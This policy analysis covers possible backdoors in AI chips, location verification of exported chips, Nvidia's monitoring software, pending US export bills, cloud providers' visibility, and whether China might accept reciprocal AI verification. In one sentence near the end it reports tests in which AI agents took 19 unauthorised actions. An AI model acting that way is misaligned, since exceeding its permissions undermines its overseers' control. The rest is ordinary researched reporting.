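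The method relies on two fixed values, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. In 2007 the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly described how these values could hide a backdoor. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains that someone who had used a secret number to generate one of the values could calculate later output after seeing 32 bytes. Nobody else could feasibly recover the secret number from P and Q. Readers of the standard could therefore tell that a backdoor was possible, but not whether anyone had the number needed to use it.

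NIST, the US standards agency, made the method part of a standard in 2006, according to iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator*. Threatpost reported that it was also the default in BSAFE, a software library that the security company RSA supplied for many encryption products. In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), suggested that the agency had sabotaged the method. Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* reports that, according to the documents, the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard. NIST and RSA then warned people not to use the method. NIST removed it in *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014) and made the removal final the following year.

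No one disputes the mathematics of the possible backdoor, and researchers have shown that an attack would be feasible against several software libraries that secure internet connections. The claim that the NSA chose the values and kept the secret number is a strong inference, not an established fact. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) note in *Dual EC* that the method was much slower than the alternatives and produced numbers that were less random, which leaves little innocent reason to prefer it. They take the leaks to indicate a systematic NSA effort at subversion.

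Others are more cautious. Project Bullrun leaves open whether anyone created the method with a backdoor, and Aarne and Petrie describe the NSA's role as speculative. NIST mentioned only concerns about a possible weakness. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) presents as fact a report that the NSA paid RSA $10 million to make the method its default, but RSA denied the allegation. None of these accounts cites a message that the NSA decrypted with the suspected backdoor.

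Confidential Computing and attestation both depend on secret keys. If a chip made its keys from predictable numbers, its maker could potentially read data and forge attestation reports without adding a transmitter, and publishing the design might not expose the problem. Aarne and Petrie think subtle weaknesses could be even harder to spot in physical protections against tampering, because the science behind them is less established than cryptography.

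### What is possible, advertised or proven

In disputes about backdoors, people easily confuse capabilities that could exist with those a supplier advertises or those somebody has demonstrably used. Hardware Trojans in AI chips belong in the first category. Baker and colleagues treat them as a threat that verification must withstand, but the security failures in their track record are not evidence that a maker has planted one. Dual_EC_DRBG was a possible backdoor with strong evidence of intent, and Crypto AG is a proven case. China's allegations about Nvidia's H20 need sorting in the same way.

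Openly disclosed access gets less attention than it deserves. CNAS notes that some companies already offer operating licences that let them deactivate certain chip features remotely. The US government was also open about the access for authorities built into the Clipper chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt voice and data. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that access feature in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites this history in opposing the Chip Security Act, the congressional bill on location checks. As introduced, the bill would also require a study of ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips. The centre fears that outsiders could exploit such mechanisms, even if the US government never abused them.

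Accusing a chip's maker of sabotage requires proof that it used hidden access, but a government deciding whether to host its rival's equipment has to plan for what the maker could do. It cannot wait for proof, which may take decades to emerge. Documentary proof about Crypto AG, a Swiss encryption company secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence, took 50 years.

The argument applies equally to Chinese-made chips. Huawei has implemented or announced a form of Confidential Computing, and as the vendor it would normally approve its chips' firmware. Washington would worry that Huawei's chips in China were leaving jobs out of their reports, or that some batches had no reporting function at all. It has little reason to fear that Huawei will read American data or switch off American computers, as long as American data centres don't use Huawei's chips.

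## What do chip tracking and cloud audits reveal, and to whom?

The United States already collects information about some AI chips after they leave the country, mainly to catch smugglers, and Congress is close to requiring much more of it. The information goes to the chips' makers and the US government, and China has no right to see any of it.

Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguishes checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and what they use it for. Chip tracking shows where a chip is. A cloud company usually knows who its customers are and can sometimes see what they run. An AI agreement would depend most on knowing what the chips are used for, which is also the hardest to find out.

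### How timed replies locate a chip

The favoured method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It works like this:

1. An operator sets up "landmark" servers at known places.
2. One of the servers sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature against the maker's records. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip, and the random number shows that nobody prepared the reply in advance.
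5. The server converts the time between sending and receiving into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip may be much closer than 1,000 km. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment delays signals, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If those delays used up 6 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within 400 km, but the server cannot measure them separately. A cheat can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer than the signal's speed allows. Radio waves travel through air at almost 300,000 km per second, faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious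 operator would set the limit at 1,500 km.

Even this rough limit is useful for enforcing export controls. If the server is in Singapore, China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km away, so a signed reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there or in mainland China. A reply after 30 milliseconds is inconclusive, because the chip could be in southern China or in Singapore with a poor connection. The operator could then try other servers or send an inspector. A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or unplugged.

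*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the US think tank IAPS, finds location verification much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. The chips would need only new software. IAPS estimates that setting up such a system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million.

An internet address is weaker evidence of location than a timed reply. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. But The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's caution that someone might have routed the traffic through China from elsewhere. Rerouting would not defeat a timed reply, because the real chip still has to sign the number and a detour only delays the answer.

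A smuggler who copied a chip's secret key could defeat location checks by having a computer in Singapore answer them in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, and their prototype correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

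The server's operator learns which chip answered, what internet address it used and how far from the server it could be. Repeated checks would also show when chips go online and offline and which ones seem to share a site. If one building held 10,000 chips, the operator could use this information to estimate the data centre's size and rough location. The operator does not learn what models the chips are training, but a rival could use a list of a country's largest AI sites to choose targets for sabotage or attack.

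### Inspections and hidden trackers

In a 2026 study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed replies with the alternatives. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged each method on whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and estimates based on a chip's network connections all fell short on security, and some had other faults.

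The researchers then compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. CSET's *Export Controls*, an overview of the centre's work, summarises the recommendation as a timed-reply system with a small number of inspections. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timed replies and thinks it is impossible to know how many smugglers they would deter.

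The comparison counts only diverted chips. An inspector in a data centre might also notice an undeclared hall of computers or a cable that isn't on the plans. A treaty verifier would care a great deal about both, so the comparison does not show that timed replies would be the better choice for an AI agreement.

In August 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. The report described the shipments as being at high risk of diversion to China, as quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers can help investigators build cases against smugglers, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Uses Secret Trackers to Trace AI Chips Diverted to China* (2025). Nvidia said it does not install tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it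 was not aware of any such programme, Fudzilla reported.

A tracker in a shipment follows the goods only until someone finds it or throws away the packaging, and it gives no information about the computing done with them. It would also be unsuitable for an agreement, because it works only if the recipient does not know about it.

### What Nvidia receives

Nvidia has built its own location software. In December 2025 TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional update that would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia now offers this kind of monitoring as Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program that reads data from the chips without changing anything and sends the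 data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

Besides location, the data include power use, temperature, the state of the hardware, system configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). Power readings for each chip could serve as the meter in the earlier example, so Nvidia might be able to detect undeclared work. How much else the readings reveal depends partly on how often the software takes them.

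*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia can use the software to confirm the chips' identities and locations when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, carries out an inspection. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will add physical checks of its own but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

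Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, far fewer than the 1.5 million H20s in China. Reports differ on how well it guards against false data. CafeF says that every Nvidia data-centre chip has a factory-installed certificate that it uses to sign its readings. TecnoAndroid says that attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although the software also runs on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

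Nvidia's announcement undercuts its own trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in March 2026 called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said to him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not answer the magazine's requests for comment. Some form of tracking is clearly feasible, since Nvidia now demands it of its customers, but whether it can withstand a capable smuggler is less certain.

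### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make a check against diversion a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. The table follows the text of *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Huizenga offered for the House's annual defence bill on 28 June. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised wording in November, so the final law could differ.

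| Clause | What it does | Who receives information |
|---|---|---|
| (a) First study | Tells the Commerce Department to assess possible mechanisms and report within 210 days | Congress |
| (b)(1) Main duty | Within a year, requires exported chips to have a mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them | BIS, if the final rule includes a reporting duty |
| (b)(2) Later additions | Orders yearly studies of stronger mechanisms, which the department may then require | Congress |
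| (b)(3) Enforcement | Lets the department verify chips' owners and locations and keep a register of them | Commerce Department |
| (b)(4) Competition | Orders yearly reviews of foreign chips and lets the department waive the rules | Congress, before a waiver |
| (c) Limits | Excludes chips in the United States and addresses kill switches | Nobody |
| (d) Chinese forces | Orders a study of how China's Rocket Force uses AI | Congress |

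The mechanism need not be inside the chip. A company could comply through regular on-site audits, timed replies to a trusted landmark server, or written confirmation by an American company that it keeps secure control of the chips and can account for all of them. The text does not specify who would run the landmark servers. The Commerce Department could list each chip's location and current user in its register and require designers, manufacturers, sellers and others in the supply chain to supply the information. No clause gives a foreign government access to the register.

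The duty to report has changed since the bill was introduced in May 2025. The Senate version required exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Under the June 2026 text, the Commerce Department decides whether to require reports. If it does, a company might have to file one whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. A broken connection could therefore trigger a report, although the text allows reasonable time for repairs.

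Under the June text, nothing in the Act should be read as directing the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip working outside a permitted area. This is weaker than a ban because it does not expressly forbid the department to require kill switches, and the next clauses preserve the department's other enforcement powers. A court might read the limit more strictly. Under a similar provision, the Act does not direct the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

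The text has no clause on monitoring workloads, so it neither requires nor forbids a mechanism that records what a chip computes. But the first study must consider how to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, and the later ones must look at ways to prevent tampering. They may also cover "any other method" that the department considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The June text omits the original bill's study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, although "any other method" could still cover it.

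If the Act became law in December 2026, the first study of stronger mechanisms would be due by December 2028, and the department would have up to two more years to require them on new exports. The department would have to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. A foreign buyer could not know today what functions American chips will need in 2030.

### Where the three bills stand

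As of 4 December 2026, none of the three bills was law, but all were close to inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose agreement the negotiators needed, had approved them on 3 December. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. They had not yet released the text of the package, and Congress still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half-century, so it will probably pass this one.

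The Chip Security Act deals with chips after export, while the AI Overwatch Act restricts the exports themselves. As introduced in the House, the AI Overwatch Act would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The later version would ban the sale to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The bill would also restrict Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. This addition came from the White House, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

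The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. Under the Act, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, then apply US controls to foreign companies. An earlier draft would have barred firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The softened version would let them do so with American permission.

### Does tracking require a backdoor?

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, denies that timed replies would create a kill switch or spyware. It says the software could not slow a chip or turn it off, so a chip moved to another country would keep working normally. It also says nobody could use the software to see models, data or computations. This is right as a description of the basic method, since the chip only has to sign a number and return it.

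A real product can collect more data than the basic method needs, as Nvidia's power and temperature readings show. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that makers could add the location checks through a firmware update. A maker that holds the signing key can already approve harmful firmware, even without the Act. But the Act could make that firmware harder to refuse, because an owner who rejected an update might fail the location check.

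Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in May 2025 that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale, that smugglers could fake locations and that the software would give hackers a new way in. It also noted that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which. The feasibility objection has since become much less convincing, but the others remain reasonable.

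Hackers and other outsiders can also get information from software that one government wants for enforcement, as Lava's discovery of the B300s illustrates. The firm found the chips because their operators had left a common Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, where anyone could look up the chips' exact model names and unique identifiers. Lava also found a flaw that let outsiders crash the tool without logging in. The tool was not Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia has fixed the flaw.

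AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect system would be valuable as an early warning, because it would help officials decide where to investigate. This is a good defence of the Act as a tool against smuggling, but it does much less to reassure the chips' owner, who has to consider what else the software could do.

### What a cloud company can see

Location checks reveal little about a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips are exactly where they should be. The company that runs the data centre is much better placed to know what is going on. What it can see depends on the service, but a typical rental looks like this:

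| Information | Ordinary rental | With Confidential Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and payments | Visible | Visible |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Visible | Visible |
| Power use and volume of network traffic | Visible | Visible |
| Code, data and models in memory | Often accessible to the provider | Hidden, if the hardware works as intended |

A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer has done from the bill, without reading any of the customer's files. Suppose a customer uses 10,000 H100s continuously for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, the job takes about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

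The bill does not show what those operations were for, but traffic patterns offer some clues. Chips that are training a model exchange large amounts of data with one another, while chips that answer users' questions send more data to the outside world. In an ordinary rental, a provider that controls the machines could often also copy the code or the model from their memory, although contracts and internal rules normally forbid it.

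Confidential Computing removes most of a cloud provider's access to a customer's workload, which also stops an honest provider from checking whether the customer is breaking the rules. The customer could make up for this by supplying an attestation that identifies the program it ran.

A provider may also be wrong about who its customer is. A Chinese developer could rent through a front company, or divide its work among several providers so that each sees only a small job. To catch this, providers would have to investigate who owns their customers and compare records with competitors.

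### The new rules on remote use

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that makes it harder for Chinese firms to rent restricted chips abroad, and it took effect on 19 November. Kasanmascheff explains that exporters now need licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data-centre operator may also need a licence to start serving such companies with chips it already has.

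The rule makes the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power decisive, so an operator in Malaysia or Singapore will have to find out where its customers are headquartered and track how much computing power they use. It doesn't obviously need to read their code. According to Martin, Nvidia has announced that it will apply the rule worldwide. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing chips, and six other South-East Asian firms on its trade blacklist.

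The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would go further by letting the department require licences for remote access. The department could then regulate the rental of computing power even where no one had shipped a new chip. It would first have to determine that the use of the equipment could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. But officials would need some idea of what a customer intended to do, which cloud records show least clearly.

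### Which government could demand the records?

Who can obtain the data depends more on the provider's nationality than on the location of the chips. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud company that receives a valid warrant must hand over customer data it controls, even data stored abroad. US export rules also require companies to keep records of covered transactions and give them to the Commerce Department on request. Nvidia is an American company, so US authorities could also use legal orders to obtain the Fleet Intelligence data.

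China has comparable powers over its own companies. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations, which would include cloud providers such as Alibaba, to assist intelligence work. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. Alibaba would therefore need Beijing's consent to meet an American request for records from a data centre in Shanghai.

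When the chips are in a third country, more than one government can demand data about their use. If a Chinese developer rents chips from an American provider in Malaysia, both Washington and the Malaysian authorities can demand the provider's records under their own laws. Beijing can order the developer to disclose its own data, but it has no comparable power over the provider. Confidential Computing limits what the provider can disclose, because it cannot hand over data it cannot decrypt. The customer's name, chip-hours and traffic records remain available.

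### From export enforcement to a treaty

All these systems serve a single government that wants to know whether China has obtained restricted chips or the use of them. Huizenga's text explicitly excludes chips inside the United States. Under an agreement with equal duties, China would need the same information about American data centres as the United States received about Chinese ones.

Verifying an agreement would also require more precise and more complete tracking than export control does. An export official may only need to know that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore, but a treaty verifier would want to know that it is in the declared building and not at a secret site 50 km away. Confirming that a chip is within 10 km of a landmark server would require a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, including the time the chip needs to compute its signature. The server would have to be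 at or very near the site, so China would need to host a server that the United States trusts, and the United States would need to host one that China trusts. Catching a fraction of smuggled chips is useful to an export official, but a treaty verifier who missed 50,000 chips could miss an entire training run.

Timed replies could still serve both purposes. Each government could put its own server at a site and send its own random numbers, so that neither would depend on the other's clock. Both would need a trustworthy list of the chips' public keys, which the chipmaker supplies. A timed check would find only chips that respond, so the governments would need other evidence to find hidden ones.

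Cloud records are harder to share. The big American providers' billing and traffic data would be excellent evidence of what American developers are doing, but China would be relying on companies that answer to the US government. The United States would have the same problem with records from Alibaba or Tencent. Each country would need to check the records against a source the provider does not control, such as an independent power meter.

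If the same system were used to verify an AI agreement and enforce export controls, China could not declare its smuggled chips without giving the Commerce Department leads that could expose its companies' suppliers to prosecution, and leaving the chips out would break the agreement from the start. The two governments could agree not to use treaty data in export cases, but China would have to trust American officials who had seen the chips' serial numbers not to act on them.

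## Does suspicion of American chips make China less likely to accept verification?

Suspicion probably makes China less willing to accept verification that runs on American chips, but nobody can say by how much. In 2025 Beijing cited American proposals to track exported chips as a reason to suspect Nvidia's H20. Since then, its decisions about buying chips seem to have had more to do with wanting to rely on Chinese suppliers than with fear of hidden functions. As far as the public record shows, Washington has never offered China a verification agreement.

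### The charge against the H20

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20. In May, members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act. The administration lifted the block in mid-July, and about a week later its AI Action Plan proposed using location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July that makers of some foreign chips, devices and software might have built in backdoors that they could trigger with special signals. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

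On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. In the announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC claimed that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light. It noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and it cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

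Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) summarised the charge as a claim that the H20 contained such technologies, but neither the translated announcement nor Xinhua's English version, in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), says so outright. Nvidia could have developed the technologies without putting them in the H20.

Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, quotes Nvidia's reply that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Chinese owners cannot easily check this, and Nvidia could still add a backdoor later through a signed firmware update.

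When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it had not opened a formal cybersecurity review of the company. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and a formal review is much more serious. The CAC opened a review of the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using Micron's products.

Even so, by late September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had "once again" told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion among China specialists. Chinese authorities had also accused Nvidia of breaking competition law, a separate issue from backdoors.

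There appears to be no public evidence of a backdoor in the H20 and no published finding from the CAC. The CAC may have secret technical evidence, but its announcement relied on what American politicians wanted and what unnamed experts thought possible. Unlike the Crypto AG case, which was proven, the H20 allegation therefore concerns a capability that could exist.

### The H200 and the detour through America

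The export rules for the H200 gave China a more specific worry. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing exports of the chip case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing by a third party in the United States. Shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity that American customers receive, and each chip is subject to a 25% tariff when it enters the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so those sold to China have to pass through the United States first.

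Three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre write in the university's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that this route has heightened Chinese concern about tampering and backdoors. The detour would give American agencies an opportunity to interfere with the chips. But Nvidia already designs the hardware and normally signs the firmware, so the detour adds little if the company is willing to cooperate with its government. It matters more if an agency wants to alter chips without Nvidia's knowledge.

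The Fudan researchers also object to the testing on principle, and better laboratory security would not answer that objection. They argue that, from Beijing's perspective, accepting tests that only one side conducts could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the rules of the supply chain.

By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that each company's American allowance may be as large as 100,000 chips, but that most must stay outside the mainland.

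CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, states that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, while several large internet companies had each received around 10,000. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the waiting chips would add about a third to the computing power that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

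The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Going by the prices in the same report, a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier, which would make 600,000 chips worth more than $20 billion. Yet Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. The stock may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

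On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing has acted against American software as well. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's AI models, alleging security flaws that allowed the United States to monitor users' activity. China has not approved any American model, and Anthropic does not officially serve Chinese users, but many researchers and company experts reached American models through proxies abroad, which the authorities had tolerated. A company that runs a model on its own servers receives whatever users type into it, so the fear of monitoring does not depend on a hidden function.

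### Security, protection or bargaining?

Beijing may be avoiding Nvidia's chips because it fears backdoors, wants to protect Chinese chipmakers, or wants concessions from Washington. Each motive should produce a different pattern of decisions.

Two reports help to separate them. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and allowed under US rules.

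| Motive | What it predicts | Facts that fit | Facts that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of backdoors | Beijing keeps American chips out of sensitive work, even without a good substitute | The State Security warning; concern about testing in America | H200s allowed for training; the RTX orders |
| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Beijing limits imports where Chinese chips are good enough and allows them elsewhere | H200s for training, Chinese chips for running models | The RTX orders |
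| Bargaining | Pressure rises around negotiations and eases after American concessions | The pressure on Nvidia during the 2025 trade talks | Limits on the H200 after Washington had approved it |

The most informative fact about Beijing's motives is that it reportedly allowed American chips for training models but restricted them for running models. A government that mainly feared theft would keep American hardware away from training, because a company's unreleased models pass through its training chips. Fear of remote disablement fits the policy better, because a company can restart an interrupted training run, whereas a service that customers use every day would fail at once. A desire to protect Chinese chipmakers fits best, because the H200 is most useful for training and Chinese chips can more easily replace it for running models.

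The RTX orders fit neither explanation well, because the cards also come from Nvidia and would compete with the chips that Beijing wants its own industry to supply. If Beijing admits them in bulk, fear of Nvidia can hardly be its main reason for holding back the H200. But the orders don't mean that Beijing will allow the imports. Chinese chipmakers may also be unable to meet demand because they are short of high-bandwidth memory.

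Bargaining explains China's resistance to Nvidia's chips better in 2025 than in 2026. The CAC summoned Nvidia about two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on the H20. One contributor to ChinaFile's discussion thought China was probably pressing the company to gain leverage over its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, who seemed to have influence with Trump. If Beijing wanted chips as a concession, it should then have welcomed the H200, but it kept its limits through three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. It may have been holding out for something better.

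Beijing also has a security reason to limit its use of American chips even if they contain no backdoor. Washington has banned a chip and allowed it again within three months, and Beijing could reasonably expect another ban. The November Reuters report attributes the limits on the H200 to concern about dependence on American technology. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar explanation for China's few orders, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

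Fear of dependence and protection of Chinese industry lead to the same policy, so China's chip purchases don't show which matters more. Together they explain most of what Beijing has done about the H200. Fear of backdoors is probably genuine too, but it probably affects commercial data centres less. The Ministry of State Security recommended Chinese chips only for confidential posts, and a government could sincerely want American hardware out of its secret sites while letting ByteDance use it. This ranking of motives is tentative because Beijing has not explained its decisions in detail and much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources.

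### What Chinese officials and scholars say about verification

Chinese leaders have spoken about controlling AI but have said little in public about checking compliance. The Chinese government's account of the September 2026 summit affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Xi repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua. Neither statement commits China to accepting inspectors or monitoring equipment.

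Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see "any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations or restrictions" on a capability as a trap. Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls.

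Sullivan was describing China's reaction to limits, not to the equipment that might check them, and an American official's view of Chinese motives is indirect evidence. Still, his account suggests that if Chinese leaders believe a limit is meant to keep China behind, they will object to it no matter who makes the power meter or how safe it is. The Geneva talks were also a poor test of technical ideas because Foreign Ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation, as ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* points out.

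Some Chinese scholars now treat verification as a practical subject. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers, including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They argue that verification could let both countries pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how the two sides could conduct research that both would trust. They caution that finding "practical, mutually acceptable arrangements" will take more research, testing and work with public authorities.

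Scholars at Tsinghua University have made related arguments. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) begins with tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) thinks the two countries are starting to agree that AI safety is important, and it wants both governments to move quickly. This work shows that a Chinese expert can discuss the subject openly, but these scholars do not speak for the government.

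Accepting verification would probably be a large step for China, because an American verifier would need access that Chinese law does not yet give to independent Chinese experts. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms at companies that offer generative AI to the public. But current rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model, the technology analyst Poe Zhao writes in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

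### Why China might accept anyway

A reciprocal agreement would give China reliable information about American data centres, which it cannot get by buying chips. Harack and colleagues outline one scheme in which both countries install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and set up another data centre that both can verify. American companies own far more computing power than Chinese ones, so China would see more activity than it revealed.

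China might also gain from the limits themselves. Suppose an agreement capped the size of training runs at a level that only American companies could reach. At first, the cap would restrict American companies but not Chinese ones. Chinese leaders might find this attractive if they don't expect to catch up, because the cap would restrain a rival they could not otherwise restrain. If they do expect to catch up, the cap would resemble the trap that Sullivan described, since it would start to restrict China just as it drew level.

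The evidence is mixed on whether China expects to catch up with the United States in AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that this complicates cooperation. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that some leaders of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch their American competitors. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. That suggests the government is more hopeful than those laboratory leaders, or at least unwilling to admit that China may stay behind.

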